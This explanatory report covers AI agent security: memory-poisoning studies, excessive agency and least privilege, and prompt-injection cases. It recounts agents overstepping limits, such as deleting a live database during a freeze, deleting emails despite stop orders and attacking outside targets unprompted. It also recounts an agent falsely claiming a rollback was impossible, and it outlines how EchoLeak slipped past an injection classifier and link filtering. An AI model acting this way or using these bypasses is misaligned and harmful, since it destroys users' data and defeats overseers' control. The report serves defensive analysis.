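| Sunil and colleagues | Question an agent with a shared memory | 27% (GPT-4o-mini), over 99% (Llama) | 7%, 0% | One question about the targeted patient, with six genuine records |
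| Wang and colleagues | Chat with the agent | 91–100% | 77–95% | Questions that contain the trigger |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Supply a document | 5.5–99.8% | 3–74% | Related requests, including cases where planting failed |
| Dash and colleagues | Supply content that the agent reads | 34% (OpenClaw), 67% (Hermes) | 17%, 65% | Related requests, only where planting worked |
| Torres and colleagues | Send an email or invitation | 98% | 60% | Requests that match the planted content, after retrieval |
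| Yang and colleagues | Add text to one tool result | 48–100% | 0–5% | All later tasks, with a full memory |

Much of the disagreement about harm comes from what each study counts, shown in the last column. Mem0 looks almost defenceless in the test by Wang and colleagues, at 91% to 95%, and fairly safe in MemoryDojo, at 2.6%. These results are compatible because the first figure counts only questions that contain a phrase designed to bring up the poison, while the second counts every later task, including many unrelated to it. The studies also define "attack success rate" differently. Dash and colleagues use it for storage, Yang and colleagues for harm in the session where the agent first reads the poison, and Wang and colleagues for harm in later answers.

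The attack's effect also depends on the memory system. Yang and colleagues repeated the tuned attack with three other models. The ranking of the memory systems changed somewhat, but A-Mem and Memora were consistently among the most affected, and Graphiti was the least affected with all four models.

The model matters most when it decides what to save. In the Hermes test, where Claude Opus 4.6 made that decision, the attack planted its content 20% of the time and succeeded 12% of the time. When Mem0 made the decision and Claude only answered the questions, the rates were 92% and 88%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model more careful about what it stores than about using what is already in its memory. Claude Sonnet's results in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues are consistent with this.

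Those two studies conflict on whether it is dangerous to let separate software save memories. The Claude Opus result suggests that it is. But Pulipaka and colleagues compared saving with and without separate software for all six of their models, and the optimised attack planted fewer false memories when separate software did the saving. The rate for memories that change what the assistant says fell from 99.8% to 75% for GPT-5.5, and from 64% to 14% for Claude Sonnet.

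The source of the false information may explain the difference. In one study, it came from somebody chatting as the user, and memory software is designed to record what users say about themselves. In the other, it came from a document, and the manager received the whole exchange, including any sign that the assistant had ignored the planted text. The surrounding software also has a strong effect. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software, so a result for one model in one product may not hold for the same model in another.

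## Why is excessive agency a separate failure?

A hostile email or a planted memory does damage only through actions the agent can take. The people who build and run the agent decide what those actions are, and they can make bad decisions long before an attack.

### The three root causes

OWASP's definition of excessive agency applies regardless of what made the model go wrong, so an auditor can find the vulnerability without knowing what might trigger it. OWASP traces the vulnerability to one or more of three root causes.

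| Root cause | What is wrong | Case from the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The agent has tools or functions that its job doesn't call for | The package that reads invoices can also pay them |
| Excessive permissions | A tool's access to another system is broader than its purpose requires | The tool that looks up suppliers logs in with an account that can also edit the supplier register |
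| Excessive autonomy | The agent can take high-impact actions that nobody has approved | The assistant can send payments that the accountant has never seen |

A tool's functionality determines which operations the model can request, while its permissions determine which operations the other system will accept. The supplier tool may offer the model only lookups, but a fault in the tool could still change the register because its account has write access. In another of OWASP's examples, a tool for opening the current user's documents logs in with an account that can open every user's documents.

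Excessive agency often builds up by accident. Developers may try a tool, switch to a better one and forget to remove the original. They may also give an agent a tool that can run any system command when it needs to run only one.

A single harmful action can have all three causes. OWASP describes a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but uses a package that can also send them. A malicious email can then trick the assistant into forwarding private information. The developer could prevent this by using a package that only reads mail, by giving the assistant a login that only permits reading, or by making the user press "send" on every draft. OWASP lists logging and rate limits separately because they can reduce the damage but don't prevent excessive agency. For example, a rate limit could reduce the number of messages the assistant forwards, but the assistant would still have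 a send function it doesn't need.

### Needed and granted actions

Let N be the set of actions a task needs, and G the set of actions the agent can take. The excess is G \ N, the actions the agent can take but the task does not need.

An action here is an operation on a particular thing, such as reading one mailbox. Paying an invoice with the accountant's approval and paying it without count as different actions, so excessive autonomy enlarges G just as an extra tool does. G also includes anything the agent can do indirectly, such as through a password that one of its tools holds. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, call this the agent's effective authority.

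They give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in projects called repositories. If the user logs the assistant in with a broad, older type of access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools there. For a user with ten repositories, G therefore contains about 400 combinations of tool and repository, and all but two are excess.

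Now let H(S) be the worst harm that any combination of actions in a set S could cause. An agent that can finish its task has every action in N, so N is part of G and

H(N) ≤ H(G)

Removing excessive agency can reduce the worst harm an agent could cause and can never increase it, whether the agent's actions result from an attack or an honest mistake.

The table applies this to an office assistant whose only job is to list the invoices that are due.

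| | No excess: it can only read and list | Excess: it can also pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hijacked** | It misreads a reminder and puts a wrong line in the list | It misreads a reminder and pays a settled bill again |
| **Hijacked** | It leaves out a real invoice or lists a false one | It sends money to the attacker |

Hijacking and excessive agency are separate problems for the firm, and solving one leaves the other in place. The second payment of a settled bill involved no attacker, so no defence against hijacking would have prevented it. Removing the payment function would have prevented it and made the hijack much less serious. But the assistant would be just as easy to hijack as before, and the accountant might still pay a false invoice because it was on the list.

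The 2026 edition of OWASP's list relies on the same separation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes it as advising developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". This is achievable for an assistant that only makes lists, but much harder when the task itself requires an important action.

### Harm from actions the task needs

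If the firm does want the assistant to pay invoices, payment is part of N. An attacker can then get paid by sending a convincing false invoice, without exploiting any excess agency.

The firm can respond by defining N more finely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires, applies to agents at several levels. It covers which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which settings the tool call may contain (such as the recipient and the amount), how much data comes back to the model, and how much authority the agent can pass on to another agent. If the assistant needs to pay only accounts in the supplier register, and only up to the amount on a purchase order, then paying a stranger's account does count as excess, and the payment software can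 refuse the payment.

But a real supplier can bill for a delivery that never arrived, using the right account and amount. Defining N as "pay genuine invoices" would not help, because the payment software can't check whether an invoice is genuine. In practice, N has to consist of conditions that software can check, and least privilege does not prevent a fraud that meets all of them. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit when restrictions on tools did little to stop inflated refunds.

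Actions that are each necessary can also be dangerous in combination. The firm may want one assistant to read mail from strangers, consult the supplier contracts and write to suppliers. Each of these is part of the job, but together they are enough to leak a contract. Parkinson and colleagues note that the danger comes from the capabilities the agent has at the same time rather than from any single tool call. The firm can't remove the danger by cutting unnecessary capabilities, because the job requires all of them. It would have to change the job, perhaps by giving the contracts to an assistant that never reads outside mail.

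OWASP's definition of excessive agency is broader than the root causes it lists. Read literally, the definition would cover the assistant that pays a false invoice, because a manipulated output leads to a damaging action. But if the assistant has no unneeded functions or permissions and its actions are adequately reviewed, an assessor would have no grounds to call its agency excessive.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

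In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems, including least privilege, which they applied to both users and programs. They said its main benefit is limiting the damage from "an accident or error", so the classic case for the rule didn't depend on an attacker either. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold any given privilege. They described their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a careful review, but the violation may turn out not to matter.

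In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing information.

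Hardy says the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own directory permission, and could not state which one it was using for a particular write. He says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the directory permission.

The compiler didn't need permission to write to the billing file, only to its statistics file and to files its users could already write to. If Tymshare had cut the permission back to the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed that instead. Hardy notes in passing that any solution must protect the statistics file too. So the excess permission and the confusion about authority were separate faults, and removing the excess permission would have reduced the damage without fixing the confusion.

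His solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and gives the right to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related this definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns how far untrusted input can influence protected data, not how many permissions a program has.

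Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) also recommends capabilities for LLM-based agents. They could limit what a confused agent can reach, but they would help less than they did with the compiler. The compiler's two kinds of write came from different pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In an agent, the same model produces every tool call, and it can't reliably identify whose request each call carries out.

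### When nobody knows N in advance

Tymshare's programmers could work out which files the compiler needed for its own purposes by reading its code. An agent's developers can't work out its needs this way, because the model chooses its actions as it runs, in response to requests it has yet to receive. If the accountant asks for a list of invoices on Monday and asks for them to be paid on Friday, the agent doesn't need the payment function until Friday. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a single set of permissions broad enough for every task will often be too broad for any one of them. The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task as it discovers more work to do.

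Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complicated when running programs can request changes to permissions. Asking a person to approve each request doesn't easily solve this problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, which suggests that many people approve them routinely.

One way to find N is by experiment. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. It counts a sensitive action, such as sending data to an outside address or running a command, as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorize it or the task didn't need it. To test whether the task needed an action, *SkillScope* runs the skill again without that action. If the main steps and the required side effects are still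 there, and the user still gets what they asked for, the action was unnecessary.

Whether an action is over-privileged depends on the user's request. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a skill for reviewing code also collects details of the user's computer and sends its report to an outside address. Both actions are legitimate if the user asked for them, but over-privileged if the user wanted only a local summary of risky changes. Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, and they note that honest developers can cause the problem by writing instructions that are too broad. But their method covers only requests that somebody has thought to test, and real users will make others.

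Some systems instead try to infer the necessary permissions from the wording of each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that the wording can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. If the model that estimates those permissions has already read the attacker's text, the attacker has some influence over the estimate.

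Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that restricting agents is the right approach. In an article from ReversingLabs, a software security company, he argues that an agent behaves differently each time it runs, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance. He also thinks that limiting agents will make them less able to find and close their own security gaps.

The point about behaviour is correct, but the firm can give the assistant a login that can't make payments without predicting what the assistant will do. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, quoted in the same article, says that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Maccherone's worry about repair is more persuasive. A function that looks unnecessary may let an agent undo its mistakes, and removing it could increase the average harm even though it can't increase the worst possible harm. That is a good reason to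 include repairs in N, which the firm can do without leaving every other function switched on.

### Is it only an amplifier?

*LLM06*, a personal online guide to OWASP's list, describes excessive agency as "an amplifier" and not an attack by itself. The extra permissions matter only once an injection succeeds or the model makes a mistake, so one could conclude that the injection and the mistake are the real faults. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to phone app makers, could suggest the same conclusion because it describes the harm mainly as the work of an attacker who tricks the model.

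Every current model makes mistakes, and the expected loss depends on both how many it makes and how much harm each one does. Excessive agency would do no harm if the model never made mistakes and nobody could fool it. But suppose the assistant misreads five reminders in a year. The result is five wrong lines if it can only make lists, but may be five wrong payments if it can also pay. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, so the payment function accounts for the whole difference. The firm can switch that function off today, whereas nobody knows how to reduce the model's error rate to zero.

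Giving an agent broad permissions can also cause mistakes. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how agents choose tools under ordinary conditions, found that models prefer tools with fewer required settings, even when they have the information to fill in more. An agent with access to both a powerful tool and a narrower one may therefore pick the powerful one because it is easier to use, which it could not do if it had only the narrower tool.

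### Is it only a new name for least privilege?

Android Developers' main remedy for excessive agency is to apply least privilege to every function the model can trigger. A security engineer could fairly object that unneeded functions and permissions just violate that principle, which dates from 1975, and that a new name adds nothing.

The objection is mostly right about those two root causes. The only difference is that least privilege is a rule for designers, and excessive agency is what a system has when it breaks that rule.

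Least privilege applies less well to excessive autonomy. An assistant that pays invoices needs access to the payment system whether or not the accountant approves each payment, so least privilege in its usual form doesn't settle whether her approval should be required. Requiring approval is closer to another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege. They argued that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because a single accident, deception or breach of trust is then not enough to open it. Similarly, if the accountant has to approve each payment, the assistant can't make one on its own.

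The ideas behind all three root causes are therefore about fifty years old. The newer difficulty is applying them to a program whose needs nobody can list in advance and which strangers can influence through ordinary text. That difficulty is a good practical reason to give the problem its own name, even though it involves no new security principle.

### The grant and the conduct

Excessive agency is a fault in what an agent has been given the power to do, while overreach is a fault in what it actually does. Either can occur without the other.

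| Case | Excessive agency? | Overreach? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should only list invoices, and it never uses its payment function | Yes | No |
| The assistant should only list invoices, but it pays a settled bill | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant should pay invoices, but it pays one on Wednesday that the accountant told it to hold until Friday | Not if the software has no way to enforce dates | Yes |

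If the payment software could have held the invoice until Friday, the assistant's power to pay it on Wednesday was also excessive. So the more precisely a firm can set permissions, the more overreach it can prevent by narrowing them.

The payment system authorised the second payment of the settled bill in the technical sense, because it accepted the assistant's login. The payment was still overreach, because overreach depends on what the accountant and the firm wanted, which was a list. A milder fault occurs when an agent uses a more powerful tool than it needs but has permission to use it for that task. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) studies this fault by letting agents choose among several tools that would all work. It counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent picks a risky tool before trying all the standard ones.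 Once the standard tools have all failed, the task may need the risky one.

Research on "over-privilege" often measures what agents do, although the term suggests what they are permitted to do. Wu and colleagues look at the actions recorded during a run, while *FORTIS* and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) look at which tools agents choose. Such studies can show how often agents use permissions they don't need, but not how many unneeded permissions they have.

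Improving an agent's choice of tools and limiting its permissions solve different problems. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* found that labelling tools with their privilege level made agents less likely to use risky tools too early. The agents still had those tools, though, so an attacker who hijacked an agent could use them. Narrow permissions block certain actions but don't show whether the agent would have taken them. If the office assistant has spent a year making lists without a payment function, its clean record is poor evidence that the firm can safely let it pay.

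## What harm do agents do without an attacker?

Agents working for honest users have deleted live data and attacked outside organisations. In the incidents below, the agent did the damage with powers that its builders or its user had given it, and nobody had planted text for it to read.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the project was also under a "code and action freeze". The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

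Two of OWASP's three root causes of excessive agency apply. The agent had excessive permissions because it could delete live data during a freeze, and excessive autonomy because nobody had to approve the command. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, since the database would have rejected the deletion if it had enforced the freeze.

Most of what is known comes from Lemkin's own posts, and the headlines overstate the lasting loss. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, the agent also produced fake data and wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered his data, according to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly.

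Nobody has established why the agent ran the command. SFist (2025) described screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main mailbox. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but in her main mailbox it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue typed several orders to stop, but none worked, and she had to run to the computer and kill the agent's processes by hand, according to HackerNoon.

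Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of a session that has grown too long. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said this made the agent lose her instruction to wait. Her explanation fits how compaction works, but it is her own diagnosis. Gizmodo reported that she lost her entire inbox, while HackerNoon wrote that the agent "bulk-trashed" hundreds of messages, so she may have been able to restore them.

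The main root cause is excessive autonomy. Yue presumably wanted the agent to delete messages once she had approved its suggestions, so it arguably needed access to the delete function, but it did not need to be able to use it without her approval. If her diagnosis is right, the only safeguard was a sentence in the context window, which the agent lost during routine compaction. Compaction would not have removed a confirmation step in the mail software. The weeks on the test inbox were also poor preparation, because a small inbox may never have triggered compaction.

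### Three more cases from 2026

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the live database at a company called PocketOS during a migration. No confirmation prompt appeared before the deletion, which again points to excessive autonomy. The backups were on the same storage volume, so a single operation was able to delete both them and the database. The account comes from Jer Crane's report of the loss on social media.

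A second case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) during tests of hacking ability in July 2026. AISI found 19 instances, across 10 of 122 runs, in which an agent acted outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in about 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of an alert.

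Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that agents in AISI's tests attacked real people and organisations without being asked to, although AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. AISI attributed the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective, IT Brief UK reported. Willison was unsurprised, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. The internet access was an excessive permission if the tests could have run on a closed network. Otherwise, the fault was that nobody had to approve contact with outside targets.

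In a more damaging case the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards to strengthen its isolation and monitoring.

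Incidents like these show that an agent can do serious damage without an attacker, but they don't show how often this happens. People post about a deleted database but not about the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong, whose number is unknown. They may also never notice an agent that reads too many files. The number of runs is known in AISI's case, but those runs were hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave.

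### Tests with a harmless request

In controlled tests, researchers give an agent an ordinary task that it can complete within its authority, along with an opportunity to exceed that authority. Because they know how many trials they ran, they can calculate how often the agent does so. The approach goes back to ToolEmu (2023), which used a language model to simulate an agent's tools so that risky actions caused no real damage.

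In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions into tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the conditions for completing it, and the specific actions that would exceed it. They expanded the set to 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account.

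The sandbox does not block unauthorised actions, so the test measures whether the agent takes them. A simulated user answers any questions the agent asks. Four models attempted every task once in each combination of two reasoning-effort levels and three software frameworks. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% included an unauthorised action. Rates ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of GLM 5.3.

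Agents overstepped their bounds in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task. In one unfinished run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a quarterly target in its workspace. It searched the user's home directory instead and read a private finance file before running out of steps.

Ordinary requests are probably safer on average than the tasks Zhang, Li and colleagues tested. Every test task was based on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, and each added pressure to do so again. The result therefore does not support their interpretation that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. However, the test counted only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed in advance, so it may have missed others.

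The 19.2% figure also includes some tasks with planted malicious instructions. Across 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection (p = 0.002). The results show that an agent can resist an attack and still exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. The lower rate under injection doesn't mean that injection is less dangerous, because the injections tested were fairly standard and attackers can search for better ones.

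### What makes overreach more likely

Telling an agent explicitly what it may touch can make it less likely to overstep. Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on requests such as tidying a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's live passwords. They ran 76 scenarios with two prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent could touch. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, omitting the statement raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

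The size of this effect is uncertain. When the researchers also varied the wording, the files and other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A second set of runs with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, gave a rate of 6.6% without the statement instead of 21.1%.

The software around the model made a larger difference. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took an out-of-scope action in the main test of 500 scenarios, with permission prompts switched off.

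| Coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates for OpenHands to its tendency to ask before continuing. OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the others, so its low rates don't come from doing less work, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. The absolute rates may be somewhat too high, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic rules had flagged turned out to be acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario.

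In the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing also overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only a correlation, and the simulated user always refused a proposal that went too far. Real users are less reliable, if the 93% approval rate that one vendor reported for its coding agent is typical. More reasoning made no overall difference to the rate of overreach, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

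Errors lead agents to use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three standard tools and three riskier ones. Every tool could do the job, but the standard ones sometimes failed with a temporary fault, such as a lost connection, that didn't justify using a riskier tool. Six of the models used a riskier tool too early in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 used one straight away 5 times, after trying one standard tool 13 times, and after trying two 35 times.

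It is unclear whether more capable models overstep more. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that they did. Across its 648 tasks, models that completed at least 90% of the work overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, at 2.9%, but it completed only 26.9% of tasks, which gave it fewer chances to overstep.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggests the opposite. Two small models had the highest rates, 64.9% and 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Choosing between tools that all work takes little skill, so a weak model has as many chances to choose badly as a strong one. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overreach, but three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, which left little variation to analyse.

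### One model, very different rates

Four of these benchmarks tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes it easier to see how much the result depends on the test.

| Test | What counts as going too far | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *When Lower Privileges Suffice* | Using a risky tool while an adequate standard one remains untried | Under 10% |
| Qu and colleagues | Changing files, or reading sensitive ones, outside the request | 1.1–27.7%, depending on the product |
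| *FORTIS*, choice of skill | Choosing a broader skill than the request needs | About 40% |
| *FORTIS*, choice of tools | Including any tool outside the smallest adequate set | 56.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Making at least one of the unauthorised calls listed for the task | 57.1% |

Cao and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt agents to overstep. Each task contains at least five opportunities to do so, and the researchers kept it only if an agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Many of the boundaries are unstated professional norms. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the agent searches a manager's mailbox for background. In most cases of overreach, as in this one, the agent gathered more data than it should have. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its rates as estimates for everyday use.

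Overstepping was usually avoidable. In 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping. But people who checked 20 random tasks judged the authorised route workable in only 70% of them, so some of the measured overstepping may reflect faulty tasks.

The high rates in *FORTIS* are also weak evidence of how often an agent would hurt someone, because its models only name the skill or tools they would use and never run them. In the second part of the test, which has 1,543 requests, adding one unnecessary tool counts as over-privilege even if that tool can only read. Across ten models, the rate on that measure was between 43.8% and 61.2%, which is good evidence that models don't look for the narrowest option unprompted.

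An agent can exceed its authority without causing harm. In 91 pairs of tasks, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared unauthorised actions that would directly harm safety or privacy with ones that would not. The agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap should have been larger if agents mostly held back from harmful actions.

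### Unrequested attacks in simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of test runs with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Such an attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had requested it, and its targets were outside the scope of the test. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The tests were fully simulated, so the attacks reached no real system.

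This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's safety overview, which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's deployment safety page also mentions a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding called the comparison between the two models "unintentionally comical".

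The two results can both be true, because ordinary coding work offers far fewer reasons to attack anyone than a hacking test with the filters off does. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill. A less capable model might attempt as many attacks but complete fewer. This doesn't reduce the harm to targets, but it matters for judging whether the model's restraint has got worse.

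OpenAI has since shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Without published rates or test conditions, outsiders can't tell how the model's overreach compares with GPT-6 Astra's.

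AISI's two sets of tests show that an agent's overreach causes harm only if the system's design allows the action. In both, agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In July, the agents had an open internet connection and the targets were real, while the tests reported in September took place in a simulation, where the agents could hurt no one.

### Permissions held and permissions used

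Systems often grant more access than a task requires. The largest audits cover ordinary software, but agents commonly inherit their access from the same systems. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are collections of small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions in total, but the applications needed only 1,896. A few extreme cases inflate the gap, because a developer can grant hundreds of permissions with a single wildcard, a symbol that stands for "everything of this type". The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

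Parkinson and colleagues note that excess authority persists because most of the people and programs that hold it never use it. An employee who could delete the customer database may work for years without considering it. Agents are less likely to leave excess authority unused, because they choose their own route to a goal, and in the tests above they often chose one that used broader access than they needed.

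Agents also get functions they don't need through the packages that connect them to other services. Many of these packages follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents tools. GitHub's official MCP package offers more than 90 tools, including high-risk ones, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Most agent software gives users no easy way to enable only the safe tools. If an update adds a tool for deleting projects, the agent usually gets it without the user's approval.

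There is less evidence on what agents' add-ons actually do. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that was supposed to chart a user's working hours but also sent the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and its command history. Their count of over-privileged skills includes skills from both malicious and careless publishers, so it can't be used to estimate harm without an attacker.

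An audit can find excessive permissions before anyone misuses them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked customers' identities for a financial business. Its tools used broad service accounts because the company's access system could not limit a login to one agent's task. A review found that the agent could do more than any customer check required. Nobody had abused a tool, but the excess access was already a compliance failure because the business was regulated.

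Reading a list of permissions isn't enough to decide which to remove. *Aletheia* (2026) tests a coding agent's permissions by removing one and repeating the task, much as Wu and colleagues test a skill's actions. The test is informative only if the removal actually reduces the agent's access. For example, removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

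## What attacks have reached deployed agents?

Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated prompt injection and memory poisoning on products that people use every day. Outside research, companies have tried to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories, and website owners have hidden instructions in their pages, often as pranks. None of the cases below documents a user losing data or money as a result. However, they leave out criminals' attacks on coding assistants through tampered software packages, so they aren't evidence that attacks on agents never cause losses.

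Each case shows a flaw, an attempt or harm. A flaw means researchers made an attack work under conditions they chose. An attempt means someone outside research put attack text where real users or their agents might encounter it, whether or not it had any effect. Harm means a real user suffered a loss.

All five demonstrations in this table show flaws, but the one on Amazon Bedrock used a test agent rather than a finished product.

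| Product | Way in | What persisted | Effect | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | An email | Nothing in memory, but the email stayed in the mailbox | Private data went to the attacker | Yes, in May 2025 |
| ChatGPT (2024) | A website or document | A memory entry | All later chats went to the attacker | Partly: the leak, but not the planting of memories |
| Gemini (2025) | A document, plus a reply from the user | False facts about the user | Gemini repeated a false fact in an answer | No fix at the time of publication |
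| Travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock (2025) | A web page | Instructions in a session summary | Booking details went to the attacker | Optional protections already existed |
| Claude Code (MemoryTrap, 2026) | A software package's installation script | Memory files and settings | Insecure programming advice | Partly |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send an employee an email. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found in January 2025 that one email was enough to steal data from Copilot's context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past four safeguards:

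1. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let the email through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The same gap applied to images, which a browser loads without a click. The attack made Copilot write private data into the address of an image, so the browser's request for the image delivered the data.
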